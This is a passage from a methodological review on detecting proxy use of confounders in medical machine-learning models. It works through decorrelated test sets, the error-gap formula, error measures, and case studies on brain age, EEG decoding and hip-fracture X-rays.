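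The steps are more informative when the researcher retrains the model at each one. Ferrari, Retico and Bacciu (2019), in *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems*, do this to compute what they call the Confounding Index. They build training sets in which the correlation b between a binary concept and the diagnosis rises in steps from 0 to 1, and train a new classifier on each. They then test every classifier on two sets. In the aligned set, the concept matches the diagnosis in every case, in the direction of the training data. In the reversed set, it always points the other way. They score both with the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, and average the difference over all values of b:

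Φ = ∫₀¹ [AUC on the aligned set − AUC on the reversed set] db.

They repeat the calculation with the training correlation in the opposite direction and take the larger result. An index of 0 means the concept never misleads the classifier, and an index near 1 means even a slight correlation in training misleads it completely. The index is valid only if performance rises steadily with b on the aligned set and falls steadily on the reversed one. If neither direction meets this condition, they leave the index undefined.

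Ferrari and colleagues applied the index to classifiers that distinguish autistic people from controls by measurements of brain structure. Handedness scored 0.01, which suggests that some autism studies have excluded left-handed people unnecessarily. Sex scored 0.43 and scanning site 0.54, and age scored above 0.6 when the two groups were 11 years apart. The site result also illustrates the difference between decodability and use. The same type of classifier could tell two sites apart with an AUC of 0.99, yet site could bias the diagnosis only moderately.

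This index describes a training method and a kind of data, and it cannot show whether one particular model relies on a concept. It also needs a lot of data, because all other important variables have to match while the concept varies. For sex, Ferrari and colleagues were left with about 150 of the 2,226 people in a collection that included only 142 autistic women and girls.

Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, vary the correlation in both training and test data. One task is to predict from a person's tweets whether they live in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the concept. They started with 6,000 users split evenly among the four combinations of city and gender, which let them construct almost any correlation by sampling. They kept the share of each city and each gender fixed and changed only the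 correlation between them, so any drop in performance had to come from that change.

A standard classifier did much worse when the test correlation was far from the training correlation. In the most extreme cases, a version that adjusted for an estimate of each user's gender scored 10 to 15 points higher on F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. But in a second task, predicting who smokes, the adjusted classifiers were about 5 points worse when the training and test correlations were equal, a loss that testing on a single decorrelated set would not have revealed.

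The direction of the change can matter too. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) varies how strongly a clinical note's label correlates with the institution that wrote it. When the correlation shifted in one direction, simple word indicators eventually outperformed sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), but the effect of backdoor adjustment depended on both the direction and the representation. Researchers comparing several models should therefore test them at correlations both above and below the one in the training data.

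Landeiro and Culotta often had to guess a user's gender, and they point out that mistakes in the concept labels make the concept's correlation with the target look weaker than it is. Such mistakes also leave some correlation in a decorrelated set. If 10% of the blood pressure labels in the four-group example are wrong at random, a set that balances the recorded labels perfectly still has a correlation of 0.28 between age and *true* blood pressure, almost half of the original 0.6. Weighting by the recorded labels leaves the same correlation, and no check that uses only the recorded labels would reveal it.

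### Testing one model on paired folds

Sometimes each value of the concept occurs with only one value of the target, so no resampling can separate them. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) examines such a case. A widely used data set contains electrical recordings from the brains of ten people who looked at 72 pictures, 12 from each of six categories such as human faces or fruit and vegetables. Each person saw each picture 72 times. Researchers trained models to recognise the category from a recording, and most put recordings of the same pictures in both the training and test data. A model could then score well by recognising individual pictures. Here the concept is the picture's identity, and a picture of a banana is always in the fruit and vegetables category.

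Kilgallen and colleagues hold some of the concept's values out of training instead of balancing them. In each round, they set aside all recordings of one picture per category, plus a twelfth of the recordings of every other picture. They train one model on the rest, then test it separately on new recordings of pictures used in training and on recordings of pictures left out of training. Both test sets have the same size and mix of categories. Since one model produces both scores, random differences between training runs can't explain a gap between them.

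The eight models from earlier papers were 4.46 to 7.94 percentage points more accurate on familiar pictures than on unfamiliar ones. (The paper's abstract gives 7.42 as the top of the range, but its results include a network whose accuracy fell from 51.26% to 43.32%.) On unfamiliar pictures, the models were still well above the chance level of about 17%, so they had also learned something about the categories.

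As a check, they also regrouped the pictures into 12 meaningless categories, each with one picture from every real category, and trained the models again. There was nothing general to learn, so a valid test should give a score near chance, about 8.3%. The eight models scored between 8.2% and 8.8% on unfamiliar pictures. On familiar ones they scored between 10.9% and 19.5%, which could have been mistaken for evidence that the brain represents the meaningless categories.

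Chyzhyk and colleagues recommend a similar approach for scanning sites, training on some and testing on others. This works best when a concept has many values, such as different pictures, hospitals or patients. It makes little sense for sex, because training only on men and testing only on women would measure how well the model transfers to a new group.

### Choosing between the methods

For a finished model and a concept with a few well-filled categories, weighting uses the pool most fully. Equal cells are a reasonable alternative when the pool is large, because they give the researcher a set of cases to inspect and avoid extreme weights. For a continuous concept with a weak correlation, either method works with bins. When the correlation is strong, gradual removal avoids the bins and the huge weights, but it can narrow the range of the target. A researcher can run the same removal on a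 hold-out pool without retraining, then draw a matched control with the same narrowed range.

Retraining in each fold is mainly useful when data are scarce, because the same person's data can help train one model and test another. The result then describes the training method on average, not the specific model that a hospital might install. The choice of method also depends on whether the correlation will persist where people use the model. Chyzhyk and colleagues give the example of a disease that makes patients move more in the scanner. Because future patients will move too, the researchers see no reason to force the model to ignore motion. They recommend using a decorrelated test set to check that the model also detects something other than motion. If one site happened to recruit more of the patients, they advise removing the effect of the site from training.

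All of these methods need far more data when handling several concepts at once, because the rare combinations multiply. Chyzhyk and colleagues suggest isolating only the concept with the strongest effect, which leaves its correlations with the others in place.

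## What the error gap measures

Rane and colleagues expect the error gap to be positive if a model uses a concept as a proxy for the target, and close to zero if it doesn't. This is usually right, but a model can rely heavily on a concept and still have a zero or negative gap, because reliance is only one of three factors that determine the gap.

### A formula for the gap

The preprint doesn't derive a formula for the gap, but a simple linear model provides one. Let y be the target and c the concept, both on a scale where the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and let ρ be their natural correlation. Suppose the model's prediction is

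ŷ = αy + βc + e,

where e is noise with variance σ² that is unrelated to y and c. A brain-age model sees only the scan and doesn't know anyone's age, so the equation describes how its predictions behave, not how it computes them. Among people with the same concept value, the prediction rises by α when the target rises by 1. Among people with the same target, it rises by β when the concept rises by 1.

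The model's error is ŷ − y = βc − (1 − α)y + e. Squaring this and averaging over everyone gives

mean squared error = (1 − α)² + β² + σ² − 2(1 − α)βρ.

Resampling selects people only by their target and concept values, so α, β and σ² stay the same. If the concept also keeps its spread, the only thing that changes is ρ, which drops to zero in the decorrelated set. The last term disappears and the error rises by

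error gap = 2(1 − α)βρ.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prove a more general result for models that receive a variable directly as an input. They scramble that input by giving each case the value from another case chosen at random, then divide the resulting error by the ordinary error. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means no reliance. For linear models, they express the ratio in terms of the coefficients and the covariances between the variables. If the concept is the scrambled input and the target is the other input, their formula gives an increase in squared error of 2(1 − α)βρ, the same as above.

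### Why shrinkage matters

The factor 1 − α measures how far the model shrinks its predictions towards the average, as most regression models do. De Lange, Anatürk and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the gap*, explain this shrinkage with the extreme case of a model that can learn nothing from the scans. It does best by predicting the median age for everyone, which is too high for young people and too low for old ones. A better model shrinks less, but some shrinkage remains as long as the scans don't determine age perfectly.

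Lee and Chen (2024) prove in *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* that shrinking predictions towards the average can reduce the squared error. For example, if a model that doesn't shrink its predictions has a squared error of 0.25 on the standardised scale, moving every prediction 20% closer to the average reduces the error to 0.2² + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.20. Training that minimises squared error therefore favours shrunken predictions.

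Shrinkage also makes a proxy useful. Suppose high blood pressure is more common among older people. A model that shrinks its age predictions toward the average will underestimate older people's ages and overestimate younger people's. If it also raises its prediction when it detects signs of high blood pressure, it will mostly do so for older people, which corrects some of the underestimates. In a decorrelated set, it raises predictions just as often for younger people, whose ages it already overestimates.

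Researchers need to measure shrinkage on held-out cases. In one of Lee and Chen's simulations, predictions from XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, showed almost no shrinkage on the training data, rising by 0.98 for each one-unit increase in the true value. On new data, they rose by only 0.32.

### How large a gap to expect for brain age

The brain-age model of Rane and colleagues has an R² of 0.75, so its mean squared error is a quarter of the variance in age. The standard deviation of age in their reference test set is 7.5 years, so the variance is 56.25 years² and the mean squared error is about 14.1 years². If predictions are right on average (for example, people with a predicted age of 60 have an average age of 60), the slope of predictions on age equals R², so 0.75 is a reasonable value for α.

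Suppose the concept is sex, its natural correlation is 0.3, and β is 0.05, an invented but not negligible weight. In a pool with equal numbers of men and women, the sexes are two standard deviations apart on the standardised scale, so their predicted ages would differ by 2 × 0.05 × 7.5 = 0.75 years at the same actual age.

The squared error rises by 2 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0075 on the standardised scale, or about 0.42 years². If errors follow a normal distribution, the mean absolute error is about 0.80 times the square root of the mean squared error, so it rises from 2.99 to 3.04 years. The gap is about 0.045 years, or 16 days. (The model's actual mean absolute error is 2.89 years, so the normal approximation is close.)

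A bias of nine months between men and women thus produces a gap of about two weeks. Even a model that made the best possible use of sex wouldn't have a much larger gap. For a given α, the squared error at the natural correlation is lowest when β = (1 − α)ρ, which is 0.075 here and gives a gap of 0.067 years. For blood pressure, with a correlation of 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.12 years. Rane and colleagues measured a gap of 0.038 years. An accurate model gains little from a proxy, so we should expect small gaps from this test even when the model uses one.

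The gap also overstates how much accuracy the model gained from the concept. In the sex example, compared with a weight of zero and the same α, the weight of 0.05 lowers the squared error by 0.28 years² at the natural correlation and raises it by 0.14 years² in the decorrelated set. The gap of 0.42 years² is the sum of the benefit and the harm.

### When the gap is zero or negative

According to the formula, the gap is zero if any of its factors is zero:

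- **β = 0.** Predictions don't vary with the concept among people with the same target.
- **ρ = 0.** The concept and target are uncorrelated in the pool. A model could add five years to the age of every man, and the gap would still be zero if sex and age were unrelated, because the control set would already be decorrelated.
- **α = 1.** The model doesn't shrink its predictions, so the concept has no systematic error to offset.

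Only β = 0 is evidence that the model doesn't rely on the concept. A model can reach α = 1 without any change in the information it uses. For example, stretching the brain-age model's predictions away from the average age by a factor of 4/3 raises α from 0.75 to 1 and removes the gap in squared error.

Brain-age researchers often do something similar on purpose. De Lange and colleagues describe a common correction that fits a line to predicted age against actual age, then shifts each prediction by the difference between the person's actual age and the line. *ReBA-Pred-Net* (2026), for example, estimates an age for each brain region and fits a separate correction for each. In the sex example, the correction would cut the gap from 0.045 to about 0.003 years, but men would still get a predicted age 0.75 years higher than women of the same age.

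The gap test therefore needs uncorrected predictions. A more basic reason to avoid the correction is that it uses each test person's true age, which the model is supposed to estimate, as *Brain Age Estimation From MRI Using Cascade Networks with Ranking Loss* (2021) points out. When de Lange and colleagues applied the correction to a UK Biobank model, the mean absolute error fell from 4.14 to 2.97 years, and the models with the worst initial predictions improved the most. *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity* (2025) reports its accuracy without the correction.

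Lee and Chen instead remove shrinkage during training. They require the average prediction to match the average true value, separately for cases below and above the overall mean. For one method, this constraint raised the slope on test data from 0.61 to 0.88, but also raised the root mean squared error from 0.54 to 0.64. If β and ρ stayed the same, the constraint would cut the error gap by more than two thirds. Comparing the gap of a model trained with the constraint to that of a model trained without it would be misleading.

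A negative gap means that the model's weight on the concept has the opposite sign to the natural correlation (or, less commonly, that α is above 1). Suppose men have larger fluid-filled spaces in the brain than women of the same age, and a model treats large spaces as a sign of age without adjusting for sex. It will overestimate men's ages relative to women's. If the men in the pool are younger on average, this bias causes more error at the natural correlation than when sex and age are decorrelated. This is not proxy use, even though the predictions depend on features that carry information about sex.

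Fisher and colleagues describe the same situation for scrambled inputs, where a model can have a reliance ratio below 1 if it treats a variable as positively correlated with the target when the correlation is negative. They note that a model that ignores the variable would often do at least as well. Three of the six gaps that Rane and colleagues measured were negative, and the largest in size was −0.069 years, for the position of the scanner table. None of the six differed significantly from zero, so chance is a simpler explanation than a model that learned the wrong sign for the effect of table position.

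### Why raw gaps can't rank concepts

The gap is proportional to the natural correlation, so a larger gap for a concept doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies on it more. The table uses the brain-age figures above and varies only the weight and the correlation.

| Weight β | Natural correlation ρ | Rise in squared error (years²) | Rise in mean absolute error (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
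| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.045 |
| 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.030 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.3 | −0.42 | −0.045 |

Doubling the weight while cutting the correlation to 0.1 makes the gap a third smaller. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) similarly argues that, in linear models, the size of a coefficient and the increase in error after scrambling are different measures of importance, because only the increase in error reflects correlations between features.

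To compare reliance, a researcher can estimate β by dividing each gap in squared error by 2(1 − α)ρ. This works poorly for weak correlations, because dividing by a small number magnifies chance variation. The raw gap estimates how much accuracy the model would lose if the correlation disappeared, which a hospital with different patients may want to know. If the correlation only fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the squared error would rise by two thirds of the gap.

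### The gap for a classifier

For a classifier, the natural measure of error is the share of cases it gets wrong. Suppose the target is melanoma and the concept is a ruler in the picture. The two agree when a melanoma has a ruler or a harmless mole has none. Then

error gap = (drop in the share of cases that agree) × (error rate when they disagree − error rate when they agree).

In the earlier ruler example, decorrelation lowers the share of cases where the ruler and the label agree from 90% to 50%. A classifier that uses only the ruler is always right when they agree and always wrong when they disagree, so its gap is 0.4 × 100 = 40 percentage points. A classifier that uses the ruler only as a hint might be wrong in 5% of agreeing cases and 15% of disagreeing ones, for a gap of 4 points. The formula also gives the 0.3-year gap in the four-group blood pressure example, where agreement fell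 by 30 percentage points and the errors differed by one year.

The formula is exact if both sets have the same share of melanomas and the same share of rulers, and if each error rate is a simple average of the rates for melanomas and moles.

When the disease is rare, the gap can be small even if the classifier depends strongly on the concept. Suppose 5% of the pictures show melanomas and the rest show moles, and rulers appear in 20% of the melanomas and 2% of the moles. Decorrelation lowers the share of pictures in which ruler and diagnosis agree from 94.1% to 92.4%. Even if the error rate is 50 points higher when they disagree, the gap is 0.9 points.

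*Balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies within each class, makes such reliance easier to see. In this example it falls by 4.5 points, because the melanomas count for half of the score instead of a twentieth. But if there are many classes, balanced accuracy can hide a problem that affects only one of them.

For example, Rane and colleagues added artificial microscope lenses to some of the melanoma pictures used to train skin-cancer models. They then compared each model's balanced accuracy on test pictures with the lenses and on the same pictures without them. The difference was 0.2 points for the model trained with lenses in 10% of melanoma pictures and 7.0 points for the one trained with lenses in 90%. Only the melanoma pictures differ between the two versions of the test set, so if the score weights all nine diagnostic classes equally, a 7.0-point difference means that the share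 of melanomas the model recognised was about 63 percentage points lower without the lenses.

This comparison removes the concept instead of decorrelating it, so it is also not quite an error gap. A decorrelated set would include harmless moles with a lens, so errors on it could be false alarms as well as missed melanomas.

### Choosing a measure of error

Some measures change when the test set has a different range of ages or a different share of patients, even if the model predicts each kind of case as well as before. Some also change when a researcher rescales the predictions.

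| Measure | Shifts with the target's spread or prevalence alone? | Changes if all predictions are rescaled? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean squared or absolute error | Yes | Yes |
| R² | Yes | Yes |
| Correlation of predicted and actual values | Yes | No |
| Accuracy | Yes, if error rates differ between classes | Yes, at a fixed threshold |
| Balanced accuracy | No | Yes, at a fixed threshold |
| AUC | No | No |
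| Precision-recall curve | Yes | No |

Chyzhyk and colleagues prefer mean absolute error for comparing different test sets because it is in the units of the target, while explained variance depends on how much the target varies. De Lange and colleagues' models for predicting age show how R² can mislead. Their CamCan model, which covers ages 18 to 87, has an R² of 0.75 and a mean absolute error of 7.4 years. Their UK Biobank model, which covers ages 45 to 82, has a lower R² of 0.53 even though its error is smaller, at 4.1 years.

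Absolute error also depends on the age range of the people tested. De Lange and colleagues trained one model on people aged 45 to 82, then tested it on groups with increasingly high minimum ages. The absolute error fell at first, because extreme ages are harder to predict and raising the minimum removed the youngest people. It then rose, because the remaining people were much older than the training average and the model underestimated their ages. For people aged 65 to 82, the model underestimated age by 6.4 years on average, and R² was negative, so predicting the group's average age for everyone would have been more accurate.

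Matching the target distribution in the two sets solves this for all of these measures. Once the variance of age is the same, R² contains the same information as squared error. In the brain-age example, R² falls from 0.750 to 0.7425. Absolute error is then a sensible default for regression, since a few very large errors affect it less than they affect squared error. The correlation between predicted and actual age is also worth reporting. In the example it falls from 0.866 to 0.862, even if someone stretches the predictions until the gap in squared error is zero.

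AUC doesn't depend on prevalence or on a classifier's threshold, which is an advantage, but it only detects changes in ranking. The score T + 0.5N from Klein's example has a perfect AUC whatever the correlation between disease and N. But if a clinic treats everyone with a score above 0.4 as sick, every healthy patient with N = 1 is a false alarm. If 10% of healthy patients have N = 1 in the control set and 50% do in the decorrelated set, the false alarm rate rises by 40 points while the AUC stays at 1. A test of a model with a fixed threshold should therefore include the error at that threshold.

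Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, is especially sensitive to prevalence. A classifier that detects 80% of patients and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy people has 89% precision if half the people in the test set are sick, but 30% if 5% are. Precision-recall curves, which plot precision against the share of patients detected, are useful for rare diseases, but even a small mismatch in prevalence between the two sets can make the curves differ as if there were an error gap.

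### Why a positive gap isn't always a problem

The error gap shows whether a model uses a proxy, but not whether it should. For example, a model might predict strokes from photographs of the retina partly by detecting damage from high blood pressure. High blood pressure causes strokes, so this model is using a real risk factor. It would still have a positive gap, as would a model that recognised which clinic took the photograph.

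Chyzhyk and colleagues argue that whether a variable is a confound depends on the question a researcher wants to answer, not on the data. Age, for example, is useful for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. But if the aim is to learn whether a brain scan adds anything to the diagnosis, a model that mostly detects age fails, because asking for someone's age is much cheaper than scanning their brain. The same error gap could therefore be acceptable in a diagnostic tool that works well but invalidate a claim about a new biomarker.

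The gap also can't show that the model detects this concept rather than another, since decorrelating one concept can weaken the target's correlations with others. And the gap applies only to the model tested. Fisher and colleagues emphasise that several models can be almost equally accurate while relying on different variables. They propose calculating the lowest and highest reliance on a variable among all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a reference model. If the lowest value is close to no reliance, developers could replace a model that uses an unwanted proxy without losing much accuracy.

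They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They couldn't inspect COMPAS, so they studied substitute models that predict its scores from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This inference depends on at least one of the accurate substitute models relying on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

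## What else changes when a test set is resampled

The formula for the error gap assumes that resampling changes only the correlation between concept and target. In real data, resampling changes other things too, and a study of hip fractures shows how hard it can be to tell these changes apart.

### The hip-fracture study

For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Radiologists' reports recorded a fracture in about 3% of them. The team ran the images through a network pre-trained on everyday photographs, reduced its output to ten numbers per image, and fitted simple regressions to those numbers.

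They did this for 20 variables: fracture itself, five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 features of the hospital process, such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. All 20 were decodable. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for the priority of the order, compared with 0.78 for fracture. Fifteen of the other 19 variables were significantly associated with fracture, so the fracture model could have used any of them as a proxy.

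To test for proxy use, Badgeley and colleagues kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and selected about as many images without a fracture. They selected these at random for the control. For the matched sets, they paired each fracture image with the most similar remaining image without a fracture. They measured similarity with Gower's dissimilarity, which scores the difference on each variable from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible) and averages the scores. Filling every combination of variables would have been impractical, because even ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations.

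| Test set | Images | Patients | Mean age | Recent fall | Scanners | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random control | 416 | 275 | 67 | 32% | 10 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 252 | 75 | 40% | 9 | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 416 | 217 | 75 | 42% | 8 | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 411 | 186 | 74 | 40% | 6 | 0.52 |

The random control has the same share of fractures as the matched sets but keeps the natural correlations. Its AUC is almost the same as the 0.78 on the full test set, so the smaller sample alone did not hurt performance. On the fully matched set, the model did no better than chance. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the patient and hospital variables were the main source of its predictions. An audit that matched only on age and sex would have missed this dependence.

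The team's other models give mixed support. Hospital variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image features did not improve it. But adding the image features to a model that used both patient and hospital variables raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91. The images therefore seem to contain a little information that the records lack, which could come from the bone or from something nobody recorded.

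### Were the matched images simply harder?

Accuracy could fall on the matched set simply because its images are harder to read, even for a model that looks only at the bone. For example, a 75-year-old who has fallen and needs an urgent X-ray may have a worn hip that resembles a broken one.

Age doesn't explain the result. Every set contains the same 207 fracture images, so only the images without fractures change. The patients without fractures were about 60 on average in the random control and about 75 in the matched sets. Nearly all of this increase came from matching on age and sex, which lowered the AUC by only 0.01. The large falls in AUC came at the later steps, when the average age hardly changed.

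The AUC probably fell from 0.77 to 0.52 because the matched images contain something that the model treats as evidence of a fracture, so they score almost as high as the fractures. Noisier images are a much less likely explanation. If the model's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.77 means that fractures score about 1.05 standard deviations higher than other images on average. For noise alone to lower the AUC to 0.52, the scores of the images without fractures would have to be about 20 times as spread out.

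That could be a trace of the scanner or of an urgent order, as Badgeley and colleagues believe, but it could also be something that looks like a fracture. They labelled the images using software they had trained to recognise reports of an acute fracture, so an image of a healing fracture might count as negative. The fully matched set also contains far fewer patients than the random control. Some of its negative images may be other X-rays of the fracture patients, which would be unusually hard to classify.

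Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching with a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had trained on emergency patients in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 on both the random control and the fully matched set, so matching doesn't always make fractures hard to detect.

Part of this stability is a ceiling effect. Raising the score of every image without a fracture by 0.3 standard deviations would lower a weak model's AUC from 0.77 to 0.70, but a nearly perfect model's only from 0.99 to 0.98. Still, the shift in New York was close to a full standard deviation, which would have lowered the Australian model's AUC to about 0.95, below its 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.0.

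The bigger problem is that the two experiments used different images. The Australian data had fewer variables to match on, and the hospital variables were less strongly associated with fracture, so matching may have changed the test set less. The Australian model also had twice as many training examples and more carefully checked labels. It used 1024 × 1024 pixel images cropped to the hip joint, while the New York model used whole X-rays at 299 × 299.

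The Gale result only partly answers the objection. A better test would run a good fracture detector on the New York sets or have radiologists read them. If their accuracy didn't drop on the matched images, difficulty could not explain the New York model's drop. Whatever the cause, that model couldn't pick out fractures among similar patients, which is where a radiologist would most want help.

### Why balancing can also raise accuracy

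Balancing a concept can also leave a set of easier cases. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted the gender of 217 people from brain scans. The concept was brain size, which correlated with gender at about 0.6. They removed people until this correlation was no longer statistically significant, which eliminated 46% of the sample in the analysis of grey matter. The classifier often did better after this, although they had expected it to do worse with so little data and without brain size to help.

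To find out why, Snoek and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets and examined the one with the largest improvement, in which the classifier's score rose from 0.59 to 0.80. The classifier misclassified 75% of the removed cases but only 20% of the retained ones. They concluded that balancing tends to remove cases that are hard to classify, and the 2019 journal version gives the same explanation. The effect is usually smaller than in this example, but the removed cases were also harder to classify in the real brain scans.

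The procedure uses only gender and brain size to choose whom to remove, and it mostly removes men with large brains and women with small ones. These people are hard to classify only if brain size hides a difference between men and women. For example, a brain measure might be higher in men but fall as brain size rises within each gender. Men's larger brains would then bring their values closer to women's, and balancing brain size would make the measure separate men from women more clearly.

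Another simulation by Snoek and colleagues fits this explanation. They varied the share of the variance in gender that a feature explains jointly with brain size. When the feature carried real information about gender, balancing improved the score only if the joint share was below about 0.15. With their settings, a feature that depends on gender alone would have a joint share of about 0.17, because gender correlates with brain size. A lower share means brain size offsets some of gender's effect on the feature, as in the example.

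Snoek and colleagues call the improvement a bias because the balanced score overstates how well the classifier would do on ordinary people without using brain size. In an audit of a finished model, the same pattern produces a negative error gap, which is correct because the model would be more accurate if the correlation disappeared. An audit also avoids another source of inflated scores. The classifier in the brain study learned from the retained cases, so it probably suited them better than the removed ones, whereas a finished model was trained before the test set was resampled.

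The stopping rule in the brain study is also risky, because a correlation can stop being significant well before it reaches zero. With the 117 people left in the grey-matter analysis, a correlation of 0.15 would not be significant and so would pass, even though it is five times the limit Rane and colleagues set for their brain-age test.

### When the categories change size

Giving every category of a concept an equal share can create a gap even if the model doesn't benefit from the correlation at all. Suppose 90% of brain scans come from one scanner and 10% from another with blurrier images. The model's average error is 2.5 years on the common scanner and 3.5 years on the other, whatever the person's age. The errors on the two sets are:

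- control set: 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.6 years
- decorrelated set with equal shares: 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 3.0 years

The gap of 0.4 years comes entirely from the larger share of blurry scans, and it would be just as large if scanner and age were uncorrelated in the pool. With two categories, this *composition error* equals the increase in the rare category's share times how much higher its error is than the other category's, here 0.4 × 1 year.

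The rarer the category, the larger the false gap that resampling can create. In Rane and colleagues' data, 2% of people have a neurological disease. The team didn't test this concept and left these people out of the training data. If the model's error were 4.5 years for them and 2.9 years for everyone else, raising their share from 2% to 50% would create a false gap of 0.77 years, more than ten times the largest gap the team measured for any concept.

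The simplest remedy is to keep the natural shares. In the scanner example, the researcher takes 90% of the people in every age bin from the common scanner and 10% from the other. Scanner and age are still independent, and the error is now 2.6 years on both sets.

A researcher may still want equal shares from each scanner, perhaps to inspect more scans from the rare one. The control then needs equal shares too, while keeping its age distribution and the natural association between scanner and age. *Iterative proportional fitting* finds a mix that meets these requirements. Suppose the pool has 500 younger and 500 older people. The rare scanner has 20 younger and 80 older people, and the common scanner has 480 younger and 420 older people.

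1. Rescale each scanner's counts to add up to 500. The rare scanner now has 100 younger and 400 older people, and the common one has 267 and 233.
2. The ages are now wrong, with 367 younger people and 633 older ones. Rescale each age group to 500. This gives 136 and 316 for the rare scanner, and 364 and 184 for the common one.
3. The scanner totals are wrong again, but by less. Repeat both steps until all the totals are right.

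The counts settle at 159 younger and 341 older people for the rare scanner, and 341 younger and 159 older people for the common one. The researcher treats these counts as target proportions and draws the largest set with those proportions that the pool allows.

This procedure preserves the odds ratio, which is 4.6 here, but the correlation rises from 0.20 to 0.36 because the correlation between two yes-or-no variables also depends on how common each category is. The error gap then reflects removing a stronger correlation than the pool contains. Keeping the natural shares avoids this problem, so it is the better default.

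Rane and colleagues used equal shares, but the change in composition probably had little effect on their results. Quantile bins already hold equal numbers of people, so balancing them barely changes the mix. Sex was split 51 to 49, so balancing it moves one percentage point of the set from one group to the other. If the group that grew had an error one year higher, the gap would change by 0.01 years.

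The results for two of their concepts, alcohol use and household income, are less certain. Alcohol use is scored from 0 to 5, so many people share the same value and the bins can't all be the same size. The largest household income category contains 30% of people, and equal shares would cut this to 20% if there are five categories. If the people added to the other categories had errors 0.2 years higher, the false gap would be 0.02 years, almost as large as the measured gap of 0.024 years. None of the team's acceptance thresholds limits how much the concept's own shares may differ between the two sets, though such a limit would be easy to add.

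Fixing the shares still doesn't remove differences in difficulty between combinations of age and concept. For example, younger people with high blood pressure might often have other illnesses that make their age hard to estimate. A decorrelated set contains more of these people, so the error could rise even if the model ignored every sign of high blood pressure. The direction of the errors gives a clue to the cause. If the model treats high blood pressure as evidence of older age, it will overestimate these people's ages more than those of other younger people. If their ages are just harder to estimate, the errors will be larger in both directions.

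### When another concept changes too

Suppose a brain-age model detects high blood pressure but not alcohol use. A test for reliance on alcohol use can still show a gap, because removing the correlation between alcohol use and age also weakens the correlation between blood pressure and age.

Let y be age, c alcohol use and c′ blood pressure, all on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose alcohol use correlates with age at 0.4, and

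c′ = 0.3y + 0.5c + noise.

In the pool, blood pressure correlates with age at 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Resampling by age and alcohol use doesn't change how blood pressure depends on either of them, so the equation still holds in the decorrelated set. But alcohol use no longer rises with age there, so its contribution disappears and the correlation falls to about 0.3. (It is 0.32 to be exact, because blood pressure also varies slightly less.)

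In the earlier brain-age example, predictions rose by 0.75 for each unit of age and by 0.05 for each unit of the concept. If that 0.05 applies to blood pressure and the model does not use alcohol, the alcohol test gives a gap of about 0.028 years, and a blood pressure test would give about 0.074. The alcohol gap is therefore more than a third of the blood pressure gap, even though the model does not use alcohol.

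If drinking causes the high blood pressure, attributing the gap to alcohol is not entirely wrong, because the model relies on features that carry information about drinking. If the two merely occur together, the test has identified the wrong concept.

The same mechanism can hide a model's reliance on a concept. If the coefficient of alcohol were −0.5 instead of 0.5, blood pressure would correlate with age at 0.1 in the pool and about 0.3 in the decorrelated set. A model that used both alcohol and blood pressure might lose accuracy when alcohol stopped being informative but regain it because blood pressure became more informative, leaving a gap near zero.

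Similarly, when Badgeley and colleagues matched on patient variables in the hip-fracture study, the odds of fracture became equal on the two most common scanners, although they had not matched on scanner. The drop in AUC from 0.76 to 0.67 may therefore partly reflect the model's use of scanner differences rather than its use of pain or falls.

Rane and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing the correlations among all eight selected concepts and age in the decorrelated set with those in the control. They did this for each concept they tested. Only the correlation between the tested concept and age should differ. They report that the others stayed the same, including a correlation of about 0.5 between the scan date and the position of the scanner table.

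The alcohol example shows that some change is unavoidable when two concepts are related among people of the same age. The check is worth doing, but it would miss small changes. With 200 people in each set, chance alone typically makes a correlation differ by about 0.1 between the sets, which can hide a real change of 0.05. The plot also shows absolute values, so a correlation that went from −0.1 to 0.1 would look unchanged. The comparison leaves out the other 22 concepts in the data, such as body mass index and imaging site.

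A correlation matrix can also miss relationships that aren't linear. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* (2022) uses a broader check, testing whether sex or recruitment site alone can still predict binge drinking in its balanced data. In an audit, a researcher could similarly try to predict the target from all the recorded concepts except the tested one, in both the decorrelated set and the control. If those concepts predict the target better in the control, resampling has changed more than the intended correlation.

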